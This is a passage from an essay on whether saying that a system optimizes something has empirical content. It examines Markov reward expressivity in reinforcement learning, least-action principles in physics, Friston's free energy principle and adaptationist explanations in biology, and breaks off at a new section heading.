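One reply to the triviality objection is to limit what the target function may depend on. Reinforcement learning offers a natural limit, because developers usually let the reward depend only on the system's current situation and latest action.

Researchers usually model the system's world as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, including a starting state, and a set of actions. For every state and action, it specifies the probability of each possible next state, and these probabilities don't depend on anything that happened earlier. A Markov reward function has the same limitation, since the reward R(s, a) depends only on the current state s and action a. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The value V of a policy is the expected total

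V = E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …]

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps from now is worth about 0.35.

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximizing the expected sum of a numerical reward. This claim, known as the reward hypothesis, resembles the first premise of the triviality objection. Whether it is true, and how informative it is, depends on which inputs the reward function may use.

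### A robot in two rooms

A robot starts in a kitchen next to a hall. At each step it can stay where it is or move to the other room, and we watch it move back and forth forever. Suppose that the reward depends only on the room, with k for each step in the kitchen and h for each step in the hall. Then the values of three policies are

alternate forever: (k + γh) ÷ (1 − γ²)

stay in the kitchen: k ÷ (1 − γ)

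move to the hall and stay there: k + γh ÷ (1 − γ)

Alternating is at least as good as staying in the kitchen only if h ≥ k, and at least as good as settling in the hall only if k ≥ h. So alternating is optimal only if both rooms are worth the same, in which case every policy is optimal. If the hall is worth 1, the kitchen 0 and γ = 0.9, alternating earns 4.7 and settling in the hall earns 9.

If the reward can also depend on the action, we can give 1 for moving and 0 for staying. Alternating then earns a discounted total of 1 ÷ (1 − γ) = 10, and any step on which the robot stays lowers that total, so alternating is uniquely optimal.

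A stationary policy chooses its action from the current state alone. The robot has four stationary policies that never randomize, since it can stay or move in each of the two rooms. Rewards on rooms can make only two of them uniquely optimal from both starting rooms, the ones that go to one room and stay there. Rewards on rooms and actions can make any of the four uniquely optimal, for instance by penalizing every departure from the policy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, therefore call the question of which tasks a Markov reward can express "rather trivial" if a task is just a policy of this kind that should be optimal.

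The restriction still excludes behavior that varies within a state. Suppose the robot that twitches left or right three times lives in a world with only one state. A Markov reward then assigns one number to each direction. If left has the higher number, LLL is uniquely optimal, and if right does, RRR is. The other six sequences are optimal only if the numbers are equal, in which case all eight tie. A coin-flipping robot produces LLL or RRR one time in four, so being uniquely optimal for some Markov reward carries 2 bits of information here. It carried none when we could write an indicator for any sequence.

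### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider three types of task that a designer might want a learning agent to do by following a reward: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies from better to worse, and an ordering of histories of a fixed length. A reward expresses a set if all the acceptable policies tie for the highest value from the starting state and every other policy has a lower value. It expresses an ordering of policies if their values fall in the same order, and an ordering of histories if their discounted total rewards do.

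For each type, the paper proves that some task in some environment has no Markov reward that expresses it. One example is enough for all three. Suppose the robot changes rooms at every step whatever it does, and presses a red or a green button in each room. Alice wants it to press different colors in the two rooms. This is the logical operation "exclusive or". If we write each policy as its kitchen color followed by its hall color, then for any Markov reward

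V(red, green) + V(green, red) = V(red, red) + V(green, green).

Both sides contain the same four rewards with the same weights, so they are equal. If the two acceptable policies were both better than the other two, the left side would be larger, so no reward expresses Alice's task. The equation also holds for the first two steps alone, so no reward expresses the corresponding ordering of histories either.

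The underlying reason is the Bellman equation for the best value V* that the robot can get from a state:

V*(s) = the maximum over actions a of R(s, a) + γE[V*(s′)],

where s′ is the next state. Which button is best in the kitchen doesn't depend on which one the robot will press in the hall. If red-green and green-red are both optimal, then both buttons are optimal in both rooms, and the robot can combine them however it likes. For the same reason, no Markov reward on a grid makes "always go in the same direction" optimal without also rewarding changes of direction.

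Alice can relax her standard by letting acceptable policies differ in value, as long as each beats every unacceptable one. If she accepts any policy that presses red at least once, a reward of 1 for red and 0 for green meets the relaxed standard, but no reward makes those three policies tie above the fourth, as the strict standard requires. Of the 15 nonempty sets of the four policies, Markov rewards can express 9 under the strict standard and 13 under the relaxed one. They cannot express "different colors" or "the same color" under either standard.

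Abel and colleagues also give a test for whether suitable rewards exist. It runs in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For each policy, they compute how often it takes each action in each state, discounting later visits. The policy's value is the sum of each frequency times its reward, so Alice's requirements become linear inequalities in the unknown rewards. For a set of acceptable policies, they need to compare each one only with the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. A linear program then finds the rewards with the largest margin between the two groups, or shows that no suitable rewards exist. The test requires that rewards can take any numerical value. If Alice must choose rewards from a finite list, a version of the problem becomes NP-hard, so probably no efficient method exists.

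The researchers applied the test to random sets of policies, usually in environments with four states, three actions and γ = 0.95, drawing 200 sets for each setting. In almost every setting, some sets were inexpressible. Larger sets and sets of more dissimilar policies were harder to express. Skalse and Abate prove a condition that helps explain this. A set contains exactly the optimal policies for some Markov reward only if it includes every policy that combines the actions the set permits in each state. With four states and three actions, there are 3⁴ = 81 policies that never randomize, and they form 3,240 pairs. If the agent can reach every state, a pair meets the condition only if its two policies differ in exactly one state, which is true of 324 pairs, or 10 percent.

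In a second experiment, an agent learned to cross a small grid containing a goal and a fire, where it slipped sideways on 35 percent of its moves. The researchers chose two very cautious policies and used the linear program to compute a reward for them. Over 50 runs, the agent quickly learned to follow one of the two. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned slightly different behavior. So a reward computed from a policy can help teach that policy, even though it would explain nothing about a system that already follows it.

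These impossibility results constrain designers more than they answer the triviality objection. Alice, the designer, has a whole set or ordering in mind. An observer who meets an unfamiliar robot usually has just one policy to explain, and if that policy is stationary and never randomizes, some Markov reward makes it optimal. To use the exclusive-or result against the objection, we would need evidence that red-green and green-red satisfy the robot's goal equally well and that the other two policies satisfy it less well, and the robot's behavior in two rooms doesn't provide that evidence.

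### When a Markov reward is enough

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues try to specify exactly which goals a Markov reward can represent. They describe a goal as a preference ordering over probability distributions on finite histories of observations and actions. One policy is at least as good as another if the distribution of histories it produces is at least as good at every length from some point onward.

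If the preferences satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, there is a utility function u on histories. We can then define the reward for taking step t after history h as the change in utility:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h).

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, apart from a constant, so the reward hypothesis holds "trivially". For a history indicator, the robot gets no reward until it takes the last step of the actual history, when it gets a reward of 1.

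A reward that depends only on the latest step requires a fifth axiom, which the paper calls temporal γ-indifference. Roughly, putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their worth by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t. To state this without utilities, the axiom uses lotteries. When γ(t) = 1, for example, a person who faces an even chance of two histories doesn't care which of them comes after an extra step t. The main theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are rewards r and discount factors γ such that

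u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts the fifth axiom to the common case in which the discount is the same at every step.

Alice's task violates this axiom. Under the axiom, a first step can shrink or erase the difference between two continuations, but never reverse it. In Alice's task, green is better in the hall after red in the kitchen, and red is better in the hall after green in the kitchen.

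Bowling and colleagues present their axioms as conditions of rationality, but the fifth looks more like a restriction on what one may want. Someone who had soup for lunch may reasonably want anything but soup for dinner, and someone who had a sandwich may want soup. If such wants count as goals, the reward hypothesis is false for Markov rewards. The claim that a system maximizes a Markov reward is then more informative, because it excludes some sensible ways of behaving.

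### Several objectives, risk and what an agent could do

Skalse and Abate treat a task as an ordering of all policies. A learning system rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so they argue that the reward has to rank the mediocre ones correctly too. They find three kinds of task that Markov rewards mostly can't express.

The first involves several objectives. Suppose a robot delivers food to two shelters, and we judge it by the shelter that gets less. Where the next delivery should go depends on where the earlier ones went, but a Markov reward can't take those earlier deliveries into account unless the state records them. The paper proves that a single Markov reward can reproduce an ordering based on several rewards only if that ordering is the same as ranking by a fixed weighted sum of those rewards. A rule that puts safety first and uses speed only to break ties fails this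 condition, except in degenerate cases.

Caution about risk causes a similar problem. We might prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and otherwise nothing, although the second has the higher average. Economists represent this caution by applying a curved function, such as a logarithm, to the total. Skalse and Abate prove that Markov rewards cannot express this if γ is at least 0.5. Two Markov rewards that rank all conceivable histories in the same order must give the same totals, apart from the choice of zero point and unit. They acknowledge an exception for tree-shaped environments, where the agent never returns to an earlier state until it reaches an end point. There we can transform the totals however we like, because only one history leads to each state and the state therefore records the past.

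Bowling and colleagues describe a case in which a cautious agent needs memory. The agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its total averages 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. If it always chooses the opposite of the first reward, its total is always 1. When the penalty for each unit of variance is above 2, the second policy is better, but the agent can follow it only by remembering the first reward.

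The third kind of task concerns what the agent could do. "Always be able to return to the starting point" requires the agent to keep that option open, whether or not it ever returns. In any given environment, we can list the states from which return is possible and penalize the rest, but making the list requires already knowing the environment. No single ordinary reward expresses such a task in every environment, unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible.

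Recent work mostly relaxes the axioms. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) drops continuity, so the reward becomes a list of numbers in order of priority, and a goal can put safety first. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies the independence axiom to chance in the environment but not to the agent's own randomizing. This allows a bonus for unpredictability, which can make a randomizing policy better than its alternatives. Such extensions help designers, but they also make it easier for a system to count as optimizing, so merely saying that a system optimizes rules out less.

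### Adding memory to the state

We can make Alice's task expressible by redefining the state to include the color the robot pressed in the previous room as well as the room it is in now. A reward of 1 for pressing the other color then expresses her task, and it depends only on the current state and action.

Researchers often do this deliberately. *Rewarding Behaviors* describes an algorithm that takes rewards for past events and automatically adds whatever the state needs to record. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) uses an example in which an office robot earns rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for completing three tasks in the right order. A reward machine, a small automaton, supplies the missing memory by tracking how far the robot has got. According to *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), reward machines can express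 an exclusive-or ordering that Markov rewards can't.

However, triviality returns if the state includes enough memory. If the state contains the entire history, no state ever recurs, and we can give 1 to every state on the path the robot actually took and 0 to all others. This reward depends only on the state, yet it makes the actual path optimal, just as the history indicator does. For the twitching robot, a clock is enough memory. If "first twitch", "second twitch" and "third twitch" are separate states, all eight sequences can be uniquely optimal, so the 2 bits fall to zero.

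We can calculate how much content the number of states leaves. Suppose a robot twitches forever, each twitch leads to a definite next state, and there are n states. Uniquely optimal behavior must come from a stationary policy, and there are only 2ⁿ of those. We observe the first T twitches, which could have formed any of 2ᵀ sequences. Being uniquely optimal for some Markov reward is therefore worth at least

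T − n bits.

For 20 twitches, the guaranteed content is 19 bits with one state, 17 bits with three, and 0 with a clock that numbers every twitch. The calculation also assumes that we chose the states beforehand. If we try a million state descriptions until one fits, we lose up to 20 more bits, which is more than we had in any of these cases.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to a language in which a number like 7 means nothing by itself, and a reward function has meaning only through the preferences over behavior that it expresses. In these terms, the state description is the vocabulary. If the state doesn't include the last color pressed, a Markov reward can't express "press the other color". This dependence on vocabulary is close to the problem with grue, because someone who can choose the vocabulary after seeing the behavior can always find words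 that fit it.

### Which states are the right ones?

To keep the content of the claim, we need a reason for choosing the states that doesn't come from the behavior we want to explain. One option is to include only what affects the chances of future events. The color of the last button doesn't affect them, so we leave it out, and Alice's task remains inexpressible. Abel and colleagues similarly assume that the environment already has its states when Alice chooses her task.

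This rule is useful because people who agree about how the world works will mostly agree on the states. But it excludes real goals, such as a traveler's wish for a round trip, if the journey leaves no trace. It also depends on how detailed our description of the world is. If a camera films the buttons, the film is part of the world, so the last color belongs in the state. A complete physical description would contain so many traces of the past that hardly any state would recur, which is the difficulty Ngo found with preferences about states. To avoid this, somebody still has to decide which traces to include in the state.

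We could instead look inside the system and include in its state only what it can sense or store. Bowling and colleagues note that a limited agent may be unable to compute a reward based on its entire history, because it would have to remember everything. A thermostat without a clock has no access to the date, so its state excludes the date. A cleaning robot that stores a list of finished rooms can have the goal of cleaning each room once. However, a robot that plays back a tape of 20 twitches also stores its position on the tape. If the state includes that position, then for every possible tape, some reward makes playing that tape uniquely optimal. Restricting the state in this way keeps us from attributing memory to a system that lacks it, but doesn't distinguish a system that pursues a goal from one that plays back a recording.

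If somebody built a system to do a job, the job can settle what its state must include. An office robot that must collect the mail before delivering anything needs a state that includes whether it has the mail, and its owner could have told us so before the robot moved. With the states fixed in advance, we can also test whether the same reward still explains the robot's behavior when the world responds differently to its actions. Abel and colleagues give an example with two environments, which we can picture as two houses, each with a kitchen and a hall. In the first house, a red button keeps the robot where it is and a green one moves it to the other room. In the second, the buttons are swapped. A robot that always presses red in the kitchen and green in the hall ends up in the kitchen in the first house and in the hall in the second. A reward on rooms can explain this behavior in either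 house alone, but no single reward on rooms makes it uniquely optimal in both. A reward of 1 for pressing red in the kitchen or green in the hall works in both houses, but only because it already lists what the robot does in each room.

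## Least action and other extremal principles in physics

The rock on the hillside perfectly optimized a target, but only one that we invented for it. Physics seems to offer a better target, one known in advance. Physicists can derive the paths of light rays, thrown balls and planets by assuming that a specific quantity is as small as possible. If that assumption is right, everything that moves is an optimizer, and no observer has to invent a target afterwards.

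### Least time and least action

A lifeguard stands 30 meters from the waterline, and a swimmer is in trouble 30 meters out and 60 meters along the beach. The lifeguard runs at 6 meters per second and swims at 1.5, so the straight line to the swimmer takes her 35 seconds. If she instead enters the water about 53 meters along the beach, she arrives in 31 seconds.

Richard Feynman used a lifeguard to explain Fermat's principle, as Glick recounts in *The Principle of Least Action and Teleological Explanation in Physics*. In 1662 Pierre de Fermat showed that light passing from air into water bends just as it would if it took the quickest path. If the path makes an angle α with the perpendicular to the surface in air and an angle β in water, the quickest path satisfies

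sin α ÷ sin β = speed in air ÷ speed in water.

This is Snell's law of refraction, and for air and water the ratio is about 1.33.

In mechanics, the corresponding quantity is the action. At each moment we subtract a body's potential energy V from its kinetic energy T, and we add up the difference over the whole motion:

S = ∫ (T − V) dt

Hamilton's principle compares the actual motion with other conceivable motions that start and end at the same places and times. Suppose a 1 kg particle covers 2 meters in 2 seconds and no forces act on it, so its potential energy V is zero. At a constant 1 m/s, its kinetic energy is half a joule and the action is 1 J s. If it instead moved at 2 m/s for one second and then rested for one second, its kinetic energy would be 2 joules for half the time and the action would be 2 J s. Any uneven motion has more action than steady motion, because when speed varies,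 the average of the squared speed is greater than the square of the average speed.

Gravity makes the comparison more interesting. A 1 kg ball leaves a hand and returns to it 2 seconds later. If we take gravity as 10 m/s² and consider parabolic motions that peak at a height of h meters, the action is

S = (4/3) · h · (h − 10).

The action is 0 if the ball stays in the hand or rises to 10 meters. It is lowest, at about −33 J s, if the ball rises to 5 meters, which is the height it actually reaches.

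### Nature's budget

People soon read a purpose into these principles. René Descartes had derived the law of refraction from an analogy with colliding balls. Leibniz wrote in 1686 that this proof was much worse than one based on final causes, the ends that processes serve. In 1744 Pierre-Louis Moreau de Maupertuis announced that Nature always works by the simplest means and uses as little action as possible. Two years later he called this principle "so wise and so worthy of the supreme Being", as *The Principle of Least Action as Interpreted by Nature* (2012) translates it.

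Maupertuis defined action differently from Hamilton. He multiplied mass by velocity and added up the product along the path, ∫ mv ds. He needed a quantity other than time because he accepted Isaac Newton's view that light consists of particles that move faster in denser materials. If that were true, the path that light takes into water would not be the quickest, but it would minimize ∫ v ds. Fermat and Maupertuis could therefore both explain the same bent ray. From the ratio of 1.33, Fermat would conclude that light is 1.33 times slower in water, and Maupertuis that it is 1.33 times faster. Similarly, we could attribute different wants to the man who burned his money, as long as we adjusted his beliefs to fit. In optics, however, we can measure the speed of light in water without looking at bent rays. Léon Foucault did so in 1850 and found that light is slower in water than in air.

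Maupertuis also had trouble applying his principle outside optics. Bodies in equilibrium don't move, so their action is zero and there is nothing to minimize. For these he minimized the action of an imagined small movement, and for collisions he minimized the action that the change in motion required. Veldman (2023), in *Mathematizing Metaphysics*, describes these as separate principles that loosely resemble one another. Someone who picks a new quantity for each kind of case is choosing targets after the fact, even if they call every quantity "action".

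According to Veldman, the idea that nature is thrifty failed largely because people tried to express it mathematically. A budget must distinguish spending from receiving, but Leonhard Euler, who supported Maupertuis, observed that the sign of the action has no significance and its zero point may have none either. The action, ∫ mv ds, also equals ∫ mv² dt, because distance is speed multiplied by time. Leibniz had held that nature conserves mv², so the critic Patrick d'Arcy asked whether nature was supposed to economize on this quantity or conserve it.

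Max Planck revived enthusiasm for the principle of least action in the 20th century. He ranked it above almost every other general law, partly because it had survived Einstein's theory of relativity when many other theorems had not. Veldman describes Planck's project as a formal unification of physics that did not assume Nature is thrifty. But Planck still sounded like Maupertuis in his 1937 lecture *Religion and Natural Science*, where he said that the photons in a ray of light behave like intelligent beings, choosing the curve that gets them to their goal soonest.

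### Local laws and stationary paths

A particle does not need to survey whole paths to obey Hamilton's principle. Suppose that we record its position once a second as x₀, x₁ and x₂. We hold the first and last positions fixed and look for the x₁ that makes the action stationary, which means that a tiny change in x₁ makes no difference to first order. The part of the action that depends on x₁ is approximately

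½m(x₁ − x₀)² + ½m(x₂ − x₁)² − V(x₁).

Setting its derivative to zero gives

m[(x₂ − x₁) − (x₁ − x₀)] = −V′(x₁).

The left side is mass times the change in velocity, and the right side is the force. This is Newton's second law, and it becomes exact as we shorten the time steps. Butterfield uses this equivalence in *Between Laws and Models* to argue against final causes. If a particle's initial position and velocity, together with the differential equations, determine its path, we can explain the path equally well by what came earlier. Joseph-Louis Lagrange, who put the principle at the center of mechanics, also regarded it as a general result of the mechanical laws, not as metaphysics.

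The word "least" is also often wrong. Hamilton's principle requires only a stationary action, and Moriconi (2021), in *Condition for minimal Harmonic Oscillator Action*, gives a short proof that a weight bobbing on a spring has the least action only if we follow it for less than half a period. Suppose the weight is 1 kg and half a period is 3.14 seconds. Over 2 seconds, a path that bulges away from the actual motion by 10 centimeters in the middle has 0.0073 J s more action. Over 4 seconds, the same bulge lowers the action by 0.0038 J s, but a deviation that goes 10 centimeters one way and then 10 centimeters the other raises it by 0.0147 J s. The actual motion is then a saddle point, with less action than some neighboring paths and more than others.

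*When action is not least* (Gray and Taylor, 2007) shows that, for a particle moving along a line, the action is a minimum over short enough times. In most potentials that don't change over time, it becomes a saddle point if the motion lasts long enough. For a free particle or a thrown ball, however, the action stays a minimum however long the motion lasts. The action is never a true maximum, because adding small, fast wiggles to a path always raises it. Even Lagrange wrote, mistakenly, that it could be one.

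Light behaves similarly. If a lamp and an eye are at opposite ends of a diameter of a circular mirror with a radius of 1 meter, the light that reaches the eye after one reflection bounces off the mirror midway between them and travels 2.83 meters. A path that bounced at a point twice as far from the lamp as from the eye would be only 2.68 meters long. The light takes the longest path with a single bounce, though a wiggly path would be longer. D'Arcy and Jean d'Alembert used such curved mirrors as counterexamples to Maupertuis.

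The claim that the bobbing weight minimizes its action is false for motion lasting longer than half a period. This failure is useful because the claim is about a definite quantity, and we can calculate that the actual motion doesn't minimize it.

Hamilton's principle also takes the end point of a motion as given. We chose 2 meters as the distance the free particle covered. If we had chosen 3 meters, steady motion would still have had the least action among the motions we compared. Glick makes the same point about light, arguing that both ends of the path are premises of the explanation and that a ray wasn't trying to hit the spot where it arrives. The source sends waves in all directions, and Fermat's principle describes whichever ray reaches the point we chose. Anyone who treats the end point as the target has therefore inferred the target from the behavior.

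Feynman asked how light could find the quickest path, and whether it somehow detects the nearby ones. His formulation of quantum theory suggests an answer. It assigns each possible path a phase, an angle proportional to the path's action, and adds up the contributions of all the paths. Near a path of stationary action, the phases almost agree and the contributions reinforce one another, while elsewhere the phases vary rapidly and the contributions cancel. The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem concludes that this removes the purpose from least action. Glick is less sure, partly because the "paths" run through an abstract space of configurations and it isn't clear in what sense they physically interfere. He prefers to treat the principle as a constraint on whole histories, like the conservation of energy, and he sees nothing "best" about a stationary value. I find this more convincing than either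 the idea that nature economizes or the claim that the principle is just a by-product of Newton's laws, since it would be a strange coincidence for such a by-product to still hold in relativity.

### Does every law of motion have an action?

Hamilton's principle rules out nearly every conceivable motion of the thrown ball. We know the ball's mass and can measure gravity by weighing something else, so nothing is left to adjust when the ball is thrown.

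The principle of least action loses its empirical content if we may choose the potential energy after seeing the motion. Suppose somebody carries a ball through the air, tracing a signature. We can invent a force that is the same everywhere at any given moment and varies over time exactly as the ball's acceleration did. Under that force, the signature has the least action of all paths with the same end points. This works for any smooth motion. To restore the principle's content, we must require one potential to account for many different throws.

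The function inside the action integral, T − V in simple cases, is called the Lagrangian. Mathematicians ask the stricter question of whether a whole law, given as equations of motion, has a Lagrangian whose stationary paths are exactly the solutions. *The inverse problem in the calculus of variations* (2020) traces the question to the late 19th century. *New progress in the inverse problem in the calculus of variations* (2014) credits it to Hermann von Helmholtz in 1887, though Nikolai Sonin had solved the case of a single equation a year earlier.

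Consider a puck of mass m that slows down because of a drag force proportional to its speed:

mẍ + cẋ = 0,

where ẋ is the velocity and ẍ the acceleration. Helmholtz found conditions that an equation must meet in order to come from a Lagrangian as it stands. For a single equation like this one, the coefficient of the velocity must equal the rate at which the coefficient of the acceleration changes. Here the first is c and the second is 0, so the puck fails. But if we multiply the equation by e^(ct/m), its solutions stay the same and it passes, because m·e^(ct/m) grows at the rate c·e^(ct/m). The Lagrangian is

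L = ½m · e^(ct/m) · ẋ²,

as if the puck had no drag and kept getting heavier.

A factor like this exists for every single equation of the same type, at least over short stretches. With two equations there may be none. In 1941 Jesse Douglas worked out completely which pairs have a Lagrangian. Here is a pair that doesn't:

ẍ = x² + y², ÿ = x.

The multiplier is now a symmetric 2 × 2 table with entries a, b, b and d. Because the forces here depend only on position, the Helmholtz conditions require these entries to stay constant along every solution and to satisfy 2ya = 2xb + d. Differentiating this equation with respect to time gives ẏa = ẋb, and differentiating again gives xa = (x² + y²)b. For almost all positions and velocities, these last two equations hold only if a and b are both zero, which makes d zero too. A table of zeros would reduce the equations of motion to 0 = 0, so this pair has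 no Lagrangian.

Some ordinary objects are also hard to treat with extremal principles. An ice skate glides forward but not sideways, which restricts its velocity but not where it can eventually go. *Variational Inverse Problems for Second Order ODEs with and without Constraints* (2026) explains that the calculus of variations is not the right way to derive the motion of such systems, because the constraints produce reaction forces.

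When a Lagrangian does exist, it may not be the only one. Butterfield gives the example of a weight that oscillates with the same frequency ω in two directions, q₁ and q₂. The usual Lagrangian (for a mass of 1) and a quite different one lead to the same equations of motion:

L₁ = ½[q̇₁² + q̇₂² − ω²(q₁² + q₂²)]

L₂ = q̇₁q̇₂ − ω²q₁q₂

Over short times the actual motion minimizes the first action. It never minimizes the second, which rises if both coordinates deviate in the same direction and falls if they deviate in opposite directions. So even if we know exactly how the weight moves, we can't tell from that which quantity is "the" action, or whether the weight minimizes it.

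### Recipes that never fail

The puck's Lagrangian already looks contrived, and some recipes work for every equation, including Douglas's hard cases. *Physical Determination of the Action* (2013) quotes the philosopher of science Bernhard Bavink, who remarked that we can regard every differential equation as the condition for some function to be a minimum or maximum, and that we have wide freedom in choosing the function.

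One recipe adds variables. Harry Bateman's *On Dissipative Systems and Related Variational Principles* (1931) gives a damped oscillator an imaginary partner. For the puck, we can call the partner's position y and write

S = ∫ y · (mẍ + cẋ) dt.

If every small change in y leaves the action unchanged to first order, the expression in parentheses must be zero at every moment, which is the puck's equation. Varying x gives the partner's equation, mÿ − cẏ = 0, under which the partner speeds up as the puck slows down. The method doesn't depend on drag, since the partner variable will force any expression we put in the parentheses to be zero. The action is then stationary but not minimal.

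For a real minimum we can use the squared error:

J = ∫ (mẍ + cẋ)² dt

A square is never negative, so J cannot be less than zero, and it equals zero exactly when the puck obeys its law throughout. J is the physical counterpart of the indicator function, which gave the top score to whatever the system did. The same construction works equally well for false laws. If we made up a law that every puck veers left, a puck that obeyed it would minimize the squared departure from that law.

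In his *Lectures on Physics* (1964), Feynman defined the "unworldliness" of the world by squaring the difference between the two sides of each physical law's equation and adding up the squares. All of physics then reduces to one equation, which sets unworldliness to zero. He pointed out that this is only a trick, because anyone who wants to use the equation has to unpack the definition and gets all the original laws back.

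The ordinary action saves work because we can derive the equations of motion from it, whereas we have to write down all of those equations before we can construct the squared error. A system of a hundred particles moving in three dimensions has 300 equations of motion, and they all follow from the single function T − V, in whatever coordinates are convenient. We can work out T and V from masses and forces measured elsewhere.

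In 1930 Gustav Herglotz proposed letting the Lagrangian depend on the action accumulated so far, which accounts for drag without adding a fictitious second system or a mass that grows over time. *When action is not least for systems with action-dependent Lagrangians* (2022) studies when such an action is a minimum. Because Herglotz's method extends the principle to more systems, saying that a system obeys some principle of this kind excludes less, although a particular Lagrangian still gives definite predictions.

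### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed an extremal principle for living things, brains and anything else that persists. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) introduces it by asking what things must do, given that they exist, whereas biologists ask what things must do in order to exist.

A "thing" here has internal states and a boundary, called a Markov blanket, that separates them from the outside. If we know the state of the boundary, we can learn nothing more about the inside from the outside, or about the outside from the inside. The boundary consists of sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. A thing that persists keeps returning to a limited range of states, so some of its sensory states are common and others are rare.

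Write p(s) for the probability of a sensory state s. The surprisal of s is −log₂ p(s), which is large for rare states. The free energy is

F = −log₂ p(s) + D,

where D measures how far the probabilities that the internal states supposedly represent are from the correct probabilities of the outside causes, given s. D is never negative, so the free energy is at least as large as the surprisal.

For example, if a lizard's skin is warm 15/16 of the time, cold skin has a surprisal of 4 bits. When its skin is cold, the lizard is in the shadow of a rock three times out of four, and otherwise a cloud has covered the sun. If the lizard's internal states represent the two causes as equally likely, D is 0.21 bits and the free energy is 4.21 bits. Correcting the internal states lowers the free energy to 4 bits. To lower it further, the lizard has to move. Once it has walked into the sun and warmed up,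 the surprisal is only 0.09 bits. According to the principle, we can read the internal and active states of anything that persists behind such a boundary as minimizing free energy, roughly by learning about the world and acting on it.

The trouble is where p comes from. Suppose a bead on a weak spring jiggles in honey, with random kicks of strength K, and drifts toward the center at a speed of kx when it is at a distance x from it. Over a long time its positions form a bell curve p(x), and

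−kx = K × the slope of ln p(x).

The bead therefore always drifts toward more probable positions, but they are more probable because the bead drifts toward them. Similarly, a rock that lies still all year has almost no surprisal, because it usually lies still. Preferred states derived from the system's own behavior are a post-hoc target, although a less flexible one than the indicator function, because the same p has to fit that behavior over a long time.

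Defenders of the free energy principle admit most of this. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* calls the principle "(almost) tautological" and compares it with Hamilton's. The principle is a piece of mathematics about things that meet a certain definition, so experiments can't refute it. They can at most show that some class of real systems doesn't meet the definition. The paper adds that least action doesn't tell anyone how to throw a ball either, but does provide what one needs to simulate a particular throw. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) repeats this position in the same words.

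In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) argue that Markov blankets began as a tool for statistical models, and that Friston's followers need extra philosophical assumptions to treat them as real boundaries between organisms and their surroundings. For example, if we know exactly when the middle domino in a falling row fell, the dominoes on its left give us no further information about those on its right. The middle domino therefore meets the statistical definition of a Markov blanket without being a sense organ.

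Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, argue instead that the principle applies to too few systems. They studied simple linear systems with random noise that they could solve exactly. The boundary the principle requires and its other assumptions held only for a narrow range of parameters. The systems that qualified affected their environments in much the same way as their environments affected them, which is unusual for living things. They also found a gap in the derivation, which treats the average change in a system's states as the change in its average state. These generally differ because the system's past still influences it.

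Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accept these calculations but deny that they undermine the principle. In their view, the critics misinterpreted how surprisal and free energy are related, especially where each reaches its minimum. Friston and several co-authors then restated the principle in terms of paths in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2023). They distinguish inert things, which have no active states, from active ones, and single out a "strange" kind that we can describe as inferring its own actions. This concedes something to the objection, because if the principle covers inert things as well as animals, falling under it can't be what makes an animal goal-directed. The distinctions between kinds have to explain that.

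If defenders define a "thing" loosely enough to include everything that persists, the principle excludes very little. But under a strict definition, they have to show that lizards and brains qualify, which the linear systems suggest is hard. The comparison with Hamilton's principle is fair but limited, because physicists can measure gravity before they throw the ball. To get the same advantage, a biologist has to estimate a lizard's usual temperatures in the spring and keep that estimate even if the lizard lies in the shade all summer.

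## Just-so stories in evolutionary biology

Biologists seem to have a target that nobody chose after seeing the behavior, namely leaving the most descendants. Animals that leave more descendants pass on more of their traits, so we can ask whether a wasp or a fly behaves in the way that leaves the most. Textbooks often take for granted that it does. Birch (2015) quotes several that say or assume that natural selection maximizes fitness, which is roughly an organism's success in leaving descendants. But biologists can rarely count a wild animal's descendants, so they usually have to argue that a trait would have helped, and such an argument is easy to think of once they have seen the trait.

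In *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm* (1979), the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that many of their colleagues reasoned like Dr. Pangloss, the character in Voltaire's *Candide* who teaches that noses exist to hold up spectacles. In their account, these "adaptationists" divided an organism into separate traits and proposed a use for each. If a trait seemed badly suited to its use, the adaptationists attributed the flaw to selection too, saying that improving the trait would have made something else worse. If the evidence went against one story, they told another without asking whether the trait had a use at all. Critics call these just-so stories, after Rudyard Kipling's tales about how animals got their spots and humps.

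In one of the paper's examples, the zoologist David Barash put a stuffed male mountain bluebird near two nests while the resident males were away, once before the females laid their eggs and twice afterwards. The returning males were much more aggressive the first time. Barash's explanation was that a male needs to drive off rivals only while they could still father his mate's chicks. Gould and Lewontin suggested that the males had simply learned that the bird was a dummy. Barash could have checked by showing other males the dummy for the first time after the eggs were laid, but he didn't. Another team tried a similar experiment on eastern bluebirds and didn't find the pattern.

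The paper criticized the idea that natural selection accounts for everything in the form of organisms, and was not an attack on Darwin. Gould confirms this target in a later interview in *The Pattern of Life's History*, where he says that natural selection "obviously happens".

### What else could explain a trait

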